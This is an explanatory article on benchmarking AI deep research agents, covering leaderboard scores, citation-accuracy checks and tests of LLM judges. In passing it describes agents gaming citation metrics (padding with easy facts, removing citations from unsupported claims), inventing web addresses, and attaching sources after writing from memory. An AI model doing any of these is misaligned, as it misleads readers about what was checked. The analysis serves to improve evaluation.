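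Newer benchmarks are designed to depend less on a single article. *RubricAtlas* (2026) draws on expert reports for criteria that suit a whole type of report. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia to build trees of related facts and turns each link into a criterion. It has 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, about 306 per task. It scores breadth (how many main branches a report covers) and depth (how far the report follows them), then takes the geometric mean. A report with 80% for breadth and 40% for depth gets √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 57%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 60%. The best of 16 agents also scored 57%. Wikipedia has many authors, but its coverage is uneven, so a report can lose marks for skipping a subject that happens to have a long entry.

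### From the first scores to the latest

When these benchmarks first appeared, no agent did very well on them. The best score on ResearchRubrics was under 68% and the best on DeepResearch Bench II was 45.4%. The most recent results for all three benchmarks come from the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* of September 2026. Meituan compared its own agent with three commercial ones, using the models shown in brackets:

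| Agent | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at first publication | 48.9 | 45.4 | 61.5 |
| LongCat | 55.3 | 51.4 | 79.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55.0 | 47.2 | 74.2 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 53.4 | 48.2 | 72.9 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 50.2 | 46.7 | 64.9 |

For ResearchRubrics, the first row shows Gemini's score without partial credit, 61.5%, because Meituan's tests didn't give partial credit either. Comparing the new scores with the better-known 67.7% would understate progress by about six points.

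LongCat leads ChatGPT by only 0.3 points on DeepResearch Bench. LongCat's reports earned roughly 23% more marks than the reference, and ChatGPT's earned 22% more. Meituan says these comparisons don't establish statistical significance. The agents also didn't all have scores for the same tasks, and Claude's result on ResearchRubrics comes from an outside source that Meituan couldn't check task by task.

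LongCat also had some advantages. Its developers had already looked at subsets of DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics while studying its design. They also built training tasks by turning review articles into questions and criteria, much as Li and colleagues did for their benchmark. LongCat had therefore trained on similar tasks, though this doesn't mean it had seen the answers. On Meituan's private benchmark, ChatGPT scored slightly higher than LongCat, 76.6 to 76.0.

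On 14 September, the official DeepResearch Bench leaderboard listed an even higher score of 56.0 for ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch. An agent can score that high only if the reference reports average less than about 7.9 out of 10. Scores can't rise much further, and the top three entries were already within a point of one another. Newer reference reports would leave more room for improvement, but they would also lower every score and make new results impossible to compare directly with earlier ones.

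The official table for DeepResearch Bench II contained only older agents, and OpenAI's was still first with 43.0. The company Mercor runs its own version, and its *DeepResearch Bench II* page lists a best score of 56.1%. Mercor's version uses 130 tasks and 9,287 criteria, so that score isn't directly comparable with Meituan's.

A change of judge lowered the score of OpenAI's older agent on DeepResearch Bench II from 45.4 to 43.0. After Google announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026, Du and colleagues replaced it with GPT-5.5 on the original DeepResearch Bench, and the later results for DeepResearch Bench II also use GPT-5.5. The new judge lowered the scores of five older agents on DeepResearch Bench II by 2 to 5 points, although part of the drop may be due to a change in which file formats and images it could read. Scores on the original benchmark rose by about one point.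 LongCat's lead over OpenAI's older agent on DeepResearch Bench II is 6 points if their scores come from different judges and 8.4 points if GPT-5.5 judges both.

Du and colleagues handled the change sensibly by putting the two judges' results on separate leaderboards and re-marking the reports from their original paper. Results for DRACO are harder to interpret. Steel.dev's table combines scores from three judges, and Steel.dev warns that the choice of judge can move a score by 10 to 25 points, so a 10-point lead in the table could come entirely from the judge. The top rows are Anthropic models judged by an Anthropic model.

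## Checking the facts and citations in a report

A judge that grades a report against a rubric usually doesn't open the report's sources, so a wrong figure with an impressive citation can get full marks. A citation check splits the report into claims, pairs each claim with its cited page, fetches the page, and has a judge decide whether the page supports the claim.

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 50 expert report tasks, illustrates the last step with a claim that multi-junction solar cells achieve efficiencies above 45% in the laboratory. The cited page gives 46.2% under concentrated light, so the claim counts as supported. A stricter judge might object that the claim omits the concentrated light, which matters to anyone planning an ordinary rooftop installation. *DeepFact* (2026), which classifies factual errors in research reports, treats omitting a necessary qualifier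 as an error.

### Citation accuracy and effective citations

DeepResearch Bench has a citation check called FACT, separate from RACE, which scores the report's quality. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement together with the web address cited for it. If several statements repeat the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one. It then checks whether the page's text supports the statement. In a sample of 100 pairs, its verdicts matched human judgments for 96% of the pairs people called supported and 92% of the pairs they called unsupported.

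Du and colleagues calculate two measures from these verdicts:

citation accuracy = average over all tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations per task = total supported pairs / number of tasks

A report with no citations gets an accuracy of 0 for its task. Here is an invented example with two tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
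| Agent A | 80 of 100 supported | 6 of 10 supported | 70% | 43 |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 supported | 9 of 10 supported | 90% | 13.5 |

Agent A has three times as many effective citations as Agent B, but its two reports also contain 24 unsupported citations, compared with 3 in Agent B's. Agent A's accuracy is 70% because the measure averages over tasks, so the ten citations in the second task count as much as the hundred in the first. If all its pairs counted equally, its accuracy would be 78%.

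The first published results had the same pattern. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini agent averaged 111.21 effective citations with an accuracy of 81.44%, while Perplexity's averaged 31.26 with an accuracy of 90.24%. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives roughly 137 pairs per Gemini report, about 25 of them unsupported, and 35 per Perplexity report, about 3 of them unsupported. A reader who wants many leads to check may prefer the Gemini report, while one who wants a short text to rely on may prefer Perplexity's.

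Neither measure weights claims by importance. A supported statement that Paris is the capital of France counts as much as a supported market estimate that a client will use to make a decision. An agent can therefore raise its effective citations by adding easy facts, and its citation accuracy by citing only its safest claims.

### Working links, relevant pages and supported claims

FACT gives the same verdict to a page about the wrong subject and a page on the right subject that lacks the cited figure. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) separately checks whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supports the claim's specific facts. The paper calls the third measure Fact Check.

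They ran 14 models in a research agent with web search: four from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two from Google and three open models. The queries came from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program, rather than a language model, extracted the citations from each report. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
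| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the commercial models, nearly all the links worked and most pages were relevant, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Someone who clicks a few links and sees pages on the right topic could easily trust the report too much.

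A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a score of 47.7% doesn't mean that the other 52.3% of claims are false. The procedure may also fail some well-supported claims. For the relevance check, the judge is given only 5,000 characters of the page. If the fact check has the same limit, a correct figure deep in a long document would count as unsupported.

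The sample may also be smaller than reported. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 queries, but some of their success rates, such as 16.7% and 93.3%, are impossible with 130 queries and possible with 30. If only 30 queries were used, the results for Pixtral Large, which produced a cited report for 16.7% of queries, come from five reports.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper's average drop of "42%" is in percentage points. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. They attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that models mix up facts when they have too many sources. But an agent with two tool calls probably writes a shorter report with simpler claims, which are easier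 to support. To separate the two explanations, a tester could have the agent write about the same list of facts at every limit.

### Claims without a citation

Writers don't repeat a citation after every sentence, so a check limited to cited sentences misses many claims that have a source. DEER sorts every claim by whether it needs outside evidence and where that evidence is. Its example about solar panels includes four of the six types:

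| Claim | Where the source is | What DEER does |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cells exceeded 45% efficiency | Cited in the sentence | Checks the cited page |
| Layering different semiconductors caused the increase | Cited earlier in the paragraph | Checks the same page |
| Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | Cited in the previous paragraph | Checks the same page |
| The new panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | Nowhere in the report | Doesn't check the claim |

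The other two types are summaries of the report itself and statements that need no citation, such as common knowledge, and neither needs checking. For the second and third claims, a model finds the earlier sentence that the claim depends on and uses that sentence's citation. In the reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the checkable claims had their own citation. Tracing the rest to earlier citations raised the share that DEER could check to about 91%.

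The tracing had a precision of about 0.71 in a test on 131 uncited claims. Han and colleagues argue that mistakes do little harm, because a claim still passes only if the borrowed page supports it. That check prevents false passes, but a well-sourced claim will probably count as unsupported if the model borrows the wrong page.

Missing the hurricane claim is a bigger gap because readers would most want that claim checked. DEER's factuality score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable ones, and a claim with no source counts toward neither number. Suppose eight of a report's ten cited claims are supported, for a score of 80%. If the agent removes the citations from the two unsupported claims and DEER finds no other source for them, the score rises to 100%. A separate measure, evidence coverage, falls from 100% to 80%, so a tester needs to look at both.

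The low scores in *Cited but Not Verified* may also be partly due to not sorting claims first. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues' program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, which can include the agent's own reasoning. DEER tries to set such sentences aside. Two people checked 100 of DEER's checkable claims by hand and found 82 supported and only 5 unsupported. The other 13 presumably cited pages that failed to load, for which the protocol has a separate label. The reports were different and DEER's sample was small, but the large gap between the two papers' results suggests that the rules for pairing claims with pages affect the score a lot.

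An unsupported claim can also come from different parts of an agent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares a report's sentences with the plan, the research notes and the list of sources that the agent's writing component received. If a wrong figure was already in the notes, the developer needs to fix the research step rather than the writing.

### Dead links and changed pages

A citation check can also go wrong because web pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses in the reports that Du and colleagues had collected. When an address returned an error or didn't connect, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classified the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the address as invented if it didn't.

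| Agent | Addresses | Dead | Probably invented | Real but gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |

These are estimates, because the archive doesn't have every page. But the distinction matters because an invented address is the agent's fault, while a real page may have disappeared after the agent read it.

Support scores overestimate reliability when some addresses are invented, as Rao and colleagues argue, but only if the tester leaves dead links out of the calculation. Suppose a report has 100 citations: 75 supported, 10 unsupported and 15 dead. Its accuracy is 75% if dead links count as failures and 88% if the tester drops them. FACT's formulas have only two verdicts, so its scores don't separate bad addresses from misread pages. If FACT counts dead links as failures, they could explain much of Gemini's 18.6% failure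 rate, although Rao and colleagues tested the links later and counted addresses rather than claims.

Working links can look dead because many publishers block automated visitors with a 403 ("forbidden") error. Rao and colleagues opened 383 such pages in a real browser and found that 99.7% were live or behind a barrier on a working site. They therefore don't count a 403 as a dead link, but Onweller and colleagues' link test does. In Rao and colleagues' larger set of expert questions, 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses returned a 403, mostly from academic publishers. A test that counts these as failures penalises an agent for citing journals instead of blogs. A partial remedy is to search for other evidence when the cited page doesn't settle the matter, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues do in *CompareDR* (2026). Their judge also records anything left unresolved.

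Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking web addresses, the share of dead links in the models' answers fell below 1%. A good link score is therefore weak evidence of careful research, since an agent can get one without reading its sources any better.

A page that has changed is harder to detect because it still loads. If an agent correctly reports an unemployment rate of 4.1% and the statistics office updates the figure the next month, the judge will see a different number and mark the claim unsupported. The tester can prevent this by saving each page when the agent reads it. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, 2025), a separate benchmark with an almost identical name, uses stored copies of web pages for a similar reason.

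### What a perfect citation score leaves out

Even if every page is saved and every verdict is correct, a citation check establishes only that the sources support the claims, and the sources may be wrong. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim and a plausible false one, both with a citation that supports them. Replacing true claims with false ones left the FACT score unchanged. This result follows from FACT's definition, and the test doesn't measure how often real agents rely on sources that support false claims.

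DEER partly addresses this problem by checking whether each source is of a reliable type, such as a journal or an official body, or an unreliable one, such as a personal blog. But a reliable source can be out of date. A report on TikTok's legal status in the United States could accurately cite a good newspaper article about a deadline that has since moved. Ben Avraham and colleagues had an agent search for current facts on 20 fast-changing topics and turn them into a checklist. Reports with current information scored 79.35, while those limited to what was known in January 2024 scored 22.34.

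They also check claims against independent searches, ignoring the report's own citations. Of three open agents, LangChain's had the best citation score but the lowest factuality score, 44.64. Smolagents' agent rarely cited anything but scored 58.15 for factuality. The agents ran on different models, so a stronger model may have made fewer mistakes, but the results show that an agent with better citations doesn't always make more accurate claims.

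Missing evidence is harder to detect. If a drug has been through twelve trials and only three found a benefit, a report that accurately cites just those three would pass every citation check. DEER's measure of source diversity wouldn't catch the omission, because it reflects only how evenly a report spreads its citations, and three favourable trials cited once each would get the maximum score. An evaluator has to search for the other nine trials to notice that they are missing. The extra searches that Wu and colleagues allow start from claims in the report, so they could still miss them.

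A report can also draw a false conclusion from true claims. Suppose it correctly cites 50% revenue growth at one company and 10% at another, then concludes that the first added more revenue. If the first grew from $2 million to $3 million and the second from $100 million to $110 million, the conclusion is wrong even though both citations are accurate. Checking one claim against one page is badly suited to such conclusions because no single page states them, and it could just as easily reject a sound one.

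Ben Avraham and colleagues tested a separate reasoning check on ten topics by inserting flaws such as circular arguments into fluent reports. The flaws lowered their reasoning score by about 40% and the RACE score by about 9%. The check requires an agent to redo some of the research, which is slower and more expensive than opening the cited pages. People also find it hard to judge whether claims are true. In *DeepFact*, unassisted specialists with PhD-level knowledge judged only 60.8% of checkable report claims correctly.

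The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (August 2026) concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage, to the reliability of the source. DEER covers parts of every link, but its reliability ratings depend mainly on the type of source.

### Right answers without evidence

Fixed-answer tests ignore citations, which is almost the opposite weakness. FACT would give a correct but uncited answer to the WorkTime question an accuracy of 0, but it could give 100% to an answer that named the wrong product and accurately cited pages about it. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from BrowseComp but checked only the citations, so an agent could do well on their test with wrong answers.

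Whether an answer is correct is only loosely related to whether its source supports it. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Bohnet and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.45 between the two. LiveDRBench's rule for materials gives credit only if both the material and the paper are right, so it catches both failures in the WorkTime example.

Checking that a cited paper supports an answer doesn't show that the agent got the answer from that paper. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues, who found that in some search-based systems, the model wrote from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match for up to 57% of citations. Such a citation still helps a reader verify the claim, but it is poor evidence that the agent found the answer by searching.

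## Testing the judge before trusting its scores

Almost every report score and citation verdict comes from a language model acting as judge, so a benchmark with excellent tasks and criteria can still rank agents wrongly if its judge is poor. Testers have three main ways of checking a judge. In a preference test, people and the judge each choose the better of two reports, and the tester counts how often they agree. In an approval test, people read the judge's marks and say whether they accept them. In a planted-fault test, the tester adds an error to a report and checks whether the judge gives it a lower score.

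A judge can do well on the preference and approval tests and badly with planted faults. Suppose one agent writes a thorough report on selenium in crops and another writes a thin one. The judge prefers the thorough report, as an expert would, and gives it 4 out of 5 for accuracy, which an expert would accept. The tester then changes one word, so that the report credits selenite fertiliser with results that belong to selenate, a different compound. The judge gives it 4 again. Only the edit shows that the judge doesn't detect the error, because choosing between a good report and a weak one takes only a rough sense of quality, and 4 is a believable mark for either version.

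### How often judges agree with people

Du and colleagues ran a preference test on 50 of DeepResearch Bench's Chinese tasks. Three experts per task scored reports from four agents, giving six pairs of reports per task and 300 in all. RACE agreed with the experts 71.3% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another (68.44%).

Such low agreement between experts limits how well any judge can do. As a rough model, suppose there are no ties and each expert independently picks the better report with probability *p*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

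*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.684, which gives *p* ≈ 0.80

A perfect judge would then match a single expert only 80% of the time, and the majority of three experts about 90% of the time. Real experts share some tastes, so their errors aren't independent, but a judge that agrees with them 71% of the time is closer to the highest possible agreement rate than it looks.

The test also does little to separate strong judges from weak ones. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (June 2026) tried seven models as judges on Du and colleagues' 200 reports. With a rubric, all seven matched the experts on 69% to 72% of pairs, and even GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, reached 69%. Without a rubric, the range was 38% to 64%. A preference test can therefore show that a rubric helps, but this one gives a tester almost no basis for choosing a judge.

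Wu and colleagues reported a much higher figure in November 2026. Their procedure, CompareDR, marks each report separately and also compares reports in pairs. It matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86.25%. All 80 preferences came from one member of the project team, who didn't know which agent had written which report. Nobody measured how often a second reviewer would have agreed, so it isn't clear how close 86.25% is to the highest agreement a judge could be expected to reach.

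The reviewer called seven of the pairs ties, and the procedure got all seven wrong. It was right on 69 of the other 73, or about 95%. A much simpler judge, the same model asked only to compare the two full reports, matched 67 of the 80 preferences, compared with the procedure's 69. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.75 to +8.75 percentage points, so the procedure's extra steps may not help.

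Agreement was lowest, at 58.75%, on which report had the better evidence. Wu and colleagues' procedure checks some important claims against outside sources, but overall agreement was 69 of 80 with or without the results in the scoring. The reviewer's overall choices probably depended more on other qualities, or the checks rarely found anything that would change the winner. In either case, a judge can score high on agreement without being good at checking facts.

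Agreement also depends on which pairs the tester keeps. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked three PhD-level annotators to rank reports of similar length and fairly similar quality. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first, and about 85% after discussing their differences. The team then discarded the cases still in dispute. Removing these hardest cases makes the remaining answers more trustworthy, but a judge will look better on them than it would on a random sample.

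### Approving the judge's marks

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a research agent called DualGraph and includes a human check of the judges that scored it. Annotators reportedly endorsed 97.5% of the judgments on ten reports. This is much higher than the agreement in any of the preference tests, but approving a judgment is much easier than predicting someone's choice.

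Suppose ten reports deserve marks between 6 and 8 out of 10, and annotators accept any mark within a point of their own. A judge that gives every report 7 would get 100% approval, even though its marks can't rank the reports. Annotators who see a sensible explanation with a mark may also not look for what the judge missed. An annotator would have to check the chemistry independently to object to the selenium report's 4 out of 5.

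Annotators' approval of a judge's verdicts is more informative when the question is narrow. An annotator can check a verdict that a page supports a claim by opening the page, but has nothing comparable to consult when checking a score for "depth".

### Planting faults

The selenium edit comes from *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026), which presents a benchmark of 472 planted faults. For each case, a language model took a report or trace from an existing research agent and rewrote one step or passage to introduce a particular fault, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators then checked that the fault was present in the new version, absent from the original, and not accompanied by other major faults. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

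The team tested 14 judges. Each judge scored the original and the edited version separately, without knowing they were a pair. The table shows the best result in each area.

| Where the fault is | Example | Cases | Best judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The agent repeats a search on one dark-matter experiment instead of moving on to another | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | A search leaves out one of the user's conditions | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
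| Final report | Two citation numbers change places | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

The chance level for these figures is below 50%, because a judge succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives everything the same mark would score 0%. One of the prompts asks for four marks from 1 to 5, which the testers average. A judge that chose all four at random would tie about 10% of the time and prefer the original in half of the remaining cases, for an accuracy of about 45%.

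Two judges with the same accuracy can also differ in how useful their scores are. Suppose both prefer the original in 45 of 100 cases, giving each an accuracy of 45%. The first ties in the other 55. It misses many faults, but whenever it scores the two versions differently, it scores the original higher. The second prefers the faulty version in 45 cases and ties in 10, so its scores are useless for telling which version is faulty. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning faults, almost certainly because it nearly always gave both versions the same score.

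Trivial faults don't explain the judges' low success rates. Some faults are very small, such as an edit that changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a sensible examiner wouldn't lower a mark out of 5 for that. But GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 43% of the cases with poor expression and on only 52% of those with invented facts, wrong citations or missing evidence. Some factual faults are impossible to spot from the report alone, though, so a judge that can open the cited pages has a better chance of catching them.

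Judges did much better when they marked a single step or passage. On faults in the final report, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 55.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5% to 56.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain is partly because the test gives the judge the passage that contains the fault. In real use, nobody knows where the faults are, so the judge has to mark every passage and may penalise sound ones. Marking the whole report worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting off topic.

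According to *Time to REFLECT*, the highest accuracies came from more expensive set-ups in which the judge compared the two versions directly and reasoned before choosing. This is unsurprising because the versions differ only in the fault. Two agents' reports on the same question differ in nearly every sentence, so comparing them directly doesn't isolate a wrong figure in the same way.

Wu and colleagues made larger changes. They revised each of 40 reports in three ways, making it better, worse, or different but equally good, and people confirmed the results. They then tested whether a procedure's scores matched the direction of each change. The table compares their own procedure with RACE.

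| Revision | CompareDR correct | RACE correct |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 17 of 39 |

Both procedures had done fairly well on preference tests, yet each missed about half of the revisions that made a report worse. The revisions mostly changed the analysis, qualifications and presentation, and kept the facts. The comparison with the preference tests is imperfect because CompareDR used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its judge for the revisions and GPT-5.5 for the 80 human preferences. Wu and colleagues also set the threshold for a tie to what worked best on these same revisions, so the results are somewhat inflated.

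### Why judges choose the wrong report

Liu and colleagues found that models were much better at choosing the right report from a pair when they compared the two directly than when they scored each one separately. Qwen3-235B chose correctly 81% of the time when it saw both reports and 52.5% of the time when it scored them separately. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 80% to 50.6%. In the individual cases Liu and colleagues examined, the models gave most reports one of a few round scores, usually 80 or 85, which led to many ties.

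The "right" answers in this test came mostly from two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, which scored the reports using the original benchmarks' criteria. People removed cases in which they completely disagreed with the result. A judge's high accuracy therefore partly reflects how closely it agrees with Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini. Liu and colleagues point out that they tested neither model and that people checked every label, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

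They also examined 52 wrong choices by three judges in detail:

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rewarded qualities outside the rubric | 63.5% | It preferred recent experiments when the rubric gave most weight to why one training method beats another |
| The judge lacked knowledge | 7.7% | It misread a Chinese unit and called a film's real box-office figure invented |
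| The judge ignored missing or invented sources | 7.7% | It preferred a report with precise figures and no references |
| The judge mistook length or layout for depth | 7.7% | It preferred a report four times as long for its diagrams, code and headings |
| The judge gave no reasoning | 13.5% | |

The box-office case involves *Nezha 2*, which earned 154.46 *yi* yuan, or about $2.1 billion. A *yi* is 100 million, but two judges treated it as a billion and called the figure impossible. They didn't object to the same figure in the competing report. In the case with no references, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the report's citations might not be real but still gave the report credit for being specific.

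The largest category of errors is harder to interpret, because the judges apparently didn't have the rubric when they chose. In the example, the question compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, as ways to train small language models. All three judges preferred a report that cited new experiments on reinforcement learning. The rubric favoured a report that explained why distillation works better, although its references mostly repeated a few older sources. An expert could reasonably have sided with the judges, so many of these "errors" are disagreements about what matters. Giving the judge the rubric is an obvious remedy.

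Qwen3-235B made most of the remaining knowledge errors, and DeepSeek-V3 made most of the remaining errors about length and layout. Several judges from different companies could therefore offset one another's weaknesses, but they would all still need the rubric.

When a judge compares reports directly, their order can also affect its verdict. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of the models they tested varied by up to 7 points depending on the order of the reports. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge changed its verdict when they swapped the order of two medical reviews. Qwen3-32B without its reasoning mode did so on 21% of pairs and GPT-5.2 on 56%. On creative writing, the rates ranged from 11% for Kimi-K2.6 to 79% for GPT-4o-mini, which was therefore choosing mostly by position.

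Wu and colleagues have the judge compare every pair in both orders and average the results. GPT-5.5 picked a different winner when the order was swapped in about 6.5% of their comparisons. In a smaller trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice of the more readable report changed with the order 20 times, and every time it chose whichever report came first.

### Length and padding

A long report could make a judge less accurate or too generous.

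Chen and colleagues tested how accurately models judged texts averaging about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys and fiction. They tested each model with and without a rubric and a reference text. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, agreed with human judgments 67.4% of the time, and the average across all combinations was 56.4%. Models also had to match the human judgments on ties, and a refusal or an input too long for the model counted as wrong, so here too a result just above 50% is hard to compare with guessing.

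The judge's accuracy fell with length on only three of the six datasets, including one of realistic research reports with their original tables and figures. On the reports from DeepResearch Bench, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest quarter, and on creative writing it didn't fall. References and rubrics usually helped, but using both was slightly worse on average than using a reference alone. References helped most when the judge only had to check a final answer, raising average accuracy from 55% to 82%.

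One of their cases suggests that judges can also score responses too high. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general software instructions, and only a few sentences covered the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The extra material may have raised the judge's score, but one case isn't enough to tell whether length was the cause.

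*RubricAtlas*, published in October 2026, has much more data on this question. Two judges marked 989 financial reports by ten agents for completeness on a scale from 0 to 100, and longer reports scored higher under both. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge, the expected difference between two reports was

9.2 × ln(length of one report / length of the other)

A report twice as long would therefore score about 6.4 points higher. With GPT-6-luna as the judge, the multiplier was 5.7, so doubling the length would add about 4 points.

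This association doesn't prove that the judges are biased towards length, because a fair judge would produce the same pattern. The score measures how many of the required analyses a report contains, and a report that compares a company with three named rivals needs more words than one that skips the comparison. An agent that reads more pages may also have more to say.

To check for length bias, a tester has to change the length of a report without adding useful content. *RubricAtlas* made 30 reports 40% longer, either by adding irrelevant text from another kind of financial report or by duplicating paragraphs. If length itself earned the extra marks, the formula predicts a gain of 9.2 × ln(1.4) ≈ 3.1 points with DeepSeek as the judge and 1.9 points with GPT-6-luna. The table shows the measured changes, with 95% confidence intervals.

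| Added text | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to +3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to +3.0) |
| Duplicated | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to +2.1) |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero, but only the interval for duplicated text with DeepSeek excludes the predicted gain. In the other three cases, the judges may still reward padding modestly.

These judges are probably also protected because they select the passages that bear on each question before marking, which filters out most irrelevant text. A judge that reads the whole report at once might react differently. The team also didn't test on-topic padding, such as general background that sounds relevant but doesn't answer the question, which is the kind an agent would be most likely to write.

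The judges' scores changed much more clearly when the team removed content. Deleting the passages that answered one question lowered that question's score from 0.64 to 0.21 with DeepSeek and from 0.57 to 0.19 with GPT-6-luna, while scores for unrelated questions hardly changed. Judges seem much better at detecting missing analysis than incorrect sentences.

### Second judges and replacement judges

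The two *RubricAtlas* judges gave the reports different scores but ranked the agents in nearly the same order. GPT-6-luna's scores were 8 points lower on average. Only three of the 45 pairs of agents changed order, and none of these had been more than two points apart. A four-point lead is therefore fairly reliable, but only if the same judge scored both agents.

The judges agreed much less about whether a report's arguments were faulty (median kappa of 0.16 across ten rules) than about whether it contained a required piece of analysis (kappa of 0.71). For one rule, about whether a report kept its sources' qualifications, DeepSeek found violations in 341 places and GPT-6-luna in 25, with only eight in common. The criteria for required analysis specify exactly what to look for, while the rules about arguments leave the judge to decide when a claim is "overstated".

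A second judge can also change the top of the ranking. When Wu and colleagues re-marked reports by four agents, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro moved LongCat above OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which built LongCat. They still chose GPT-5.5 over Gemini as their main judge because its verdicts were more consistent when they swapped the order of the reports.

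When a benchmark replaces its judge, its old scores are no longer directly comparable with new ones. DeepResearch Bench switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and its scores changed less than those of DeepResearch Bench II did when that benchmark switched to GPT-5.5. This is partly because RACE, DeepResearch Bench's scoring method, compares each report with a reference. If a new judge gives both of them 20% fewer marks, the score stays the same. DeepResearch Bench II counts the criteria a report meets, so a stricter judge lowers its scores directly.

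A new judge can change each agent's score by a different amount, so subtracting the average change from the old scores wouldn't make them comparable with the new ones. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to re-score other agents' existing DeepResearch Bench reports to compare those agents fairly with DualGraph. The table shows the new scores beside the first published ones.

| Agent | First published score | Score from GPT-4.1 |
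|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 48.9 | 52.5 |
| OpenAI | 47.0 | 46.7 |
| Perplexity | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| Grok | 40.2 | 41.0 |

Gemini gained 3.6 points, while OpenAI's agent lost a little. Some of Gemini's gain may be due to newer reports, since the benchmark adds them over time. DualGraph scored 53.1, about half a point above Gemini when the same judge scored both. The lead would have been about 4 points if Shi and colleagues had used Gemini's old published score.

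Reports can be re-marked only if someone has kept them. If they are missing, the old score can stay on a separate leaderboard, as Du and colleagues arranged, but it can't be converted to a score from the new judge. Du and colleagues measured the 71.3% agreement with experts using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, so that figure doesn't carry over to GPT-5.5, which needs its own test.

### A procedure for validating a judge

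Anyone who plans to rely on a judge can run five checks on a sample of reports like the ones it will mark.

1. Mark the same reports several times without changing anything. DeepSeek's average in the *RubricAtlas* padding test moved by 2.5 points on a simple re-run, so any smaller effect in the later checks could be noise.
2. Plant one fault in each of a set of sound reports, and choose faults that would matter to the reader, such as a wrong figure or a missing qualification. Count separately how often the score falls, stays the same and rises. Include some harmless rewrites to see whether the judge penalises any change at all. With 40 faults, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and with 200 it is about 7.
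3. If the judge compares reports, show it every pair in both orders. Count a pair as a tie if the winner changes, and publish how often that happens.
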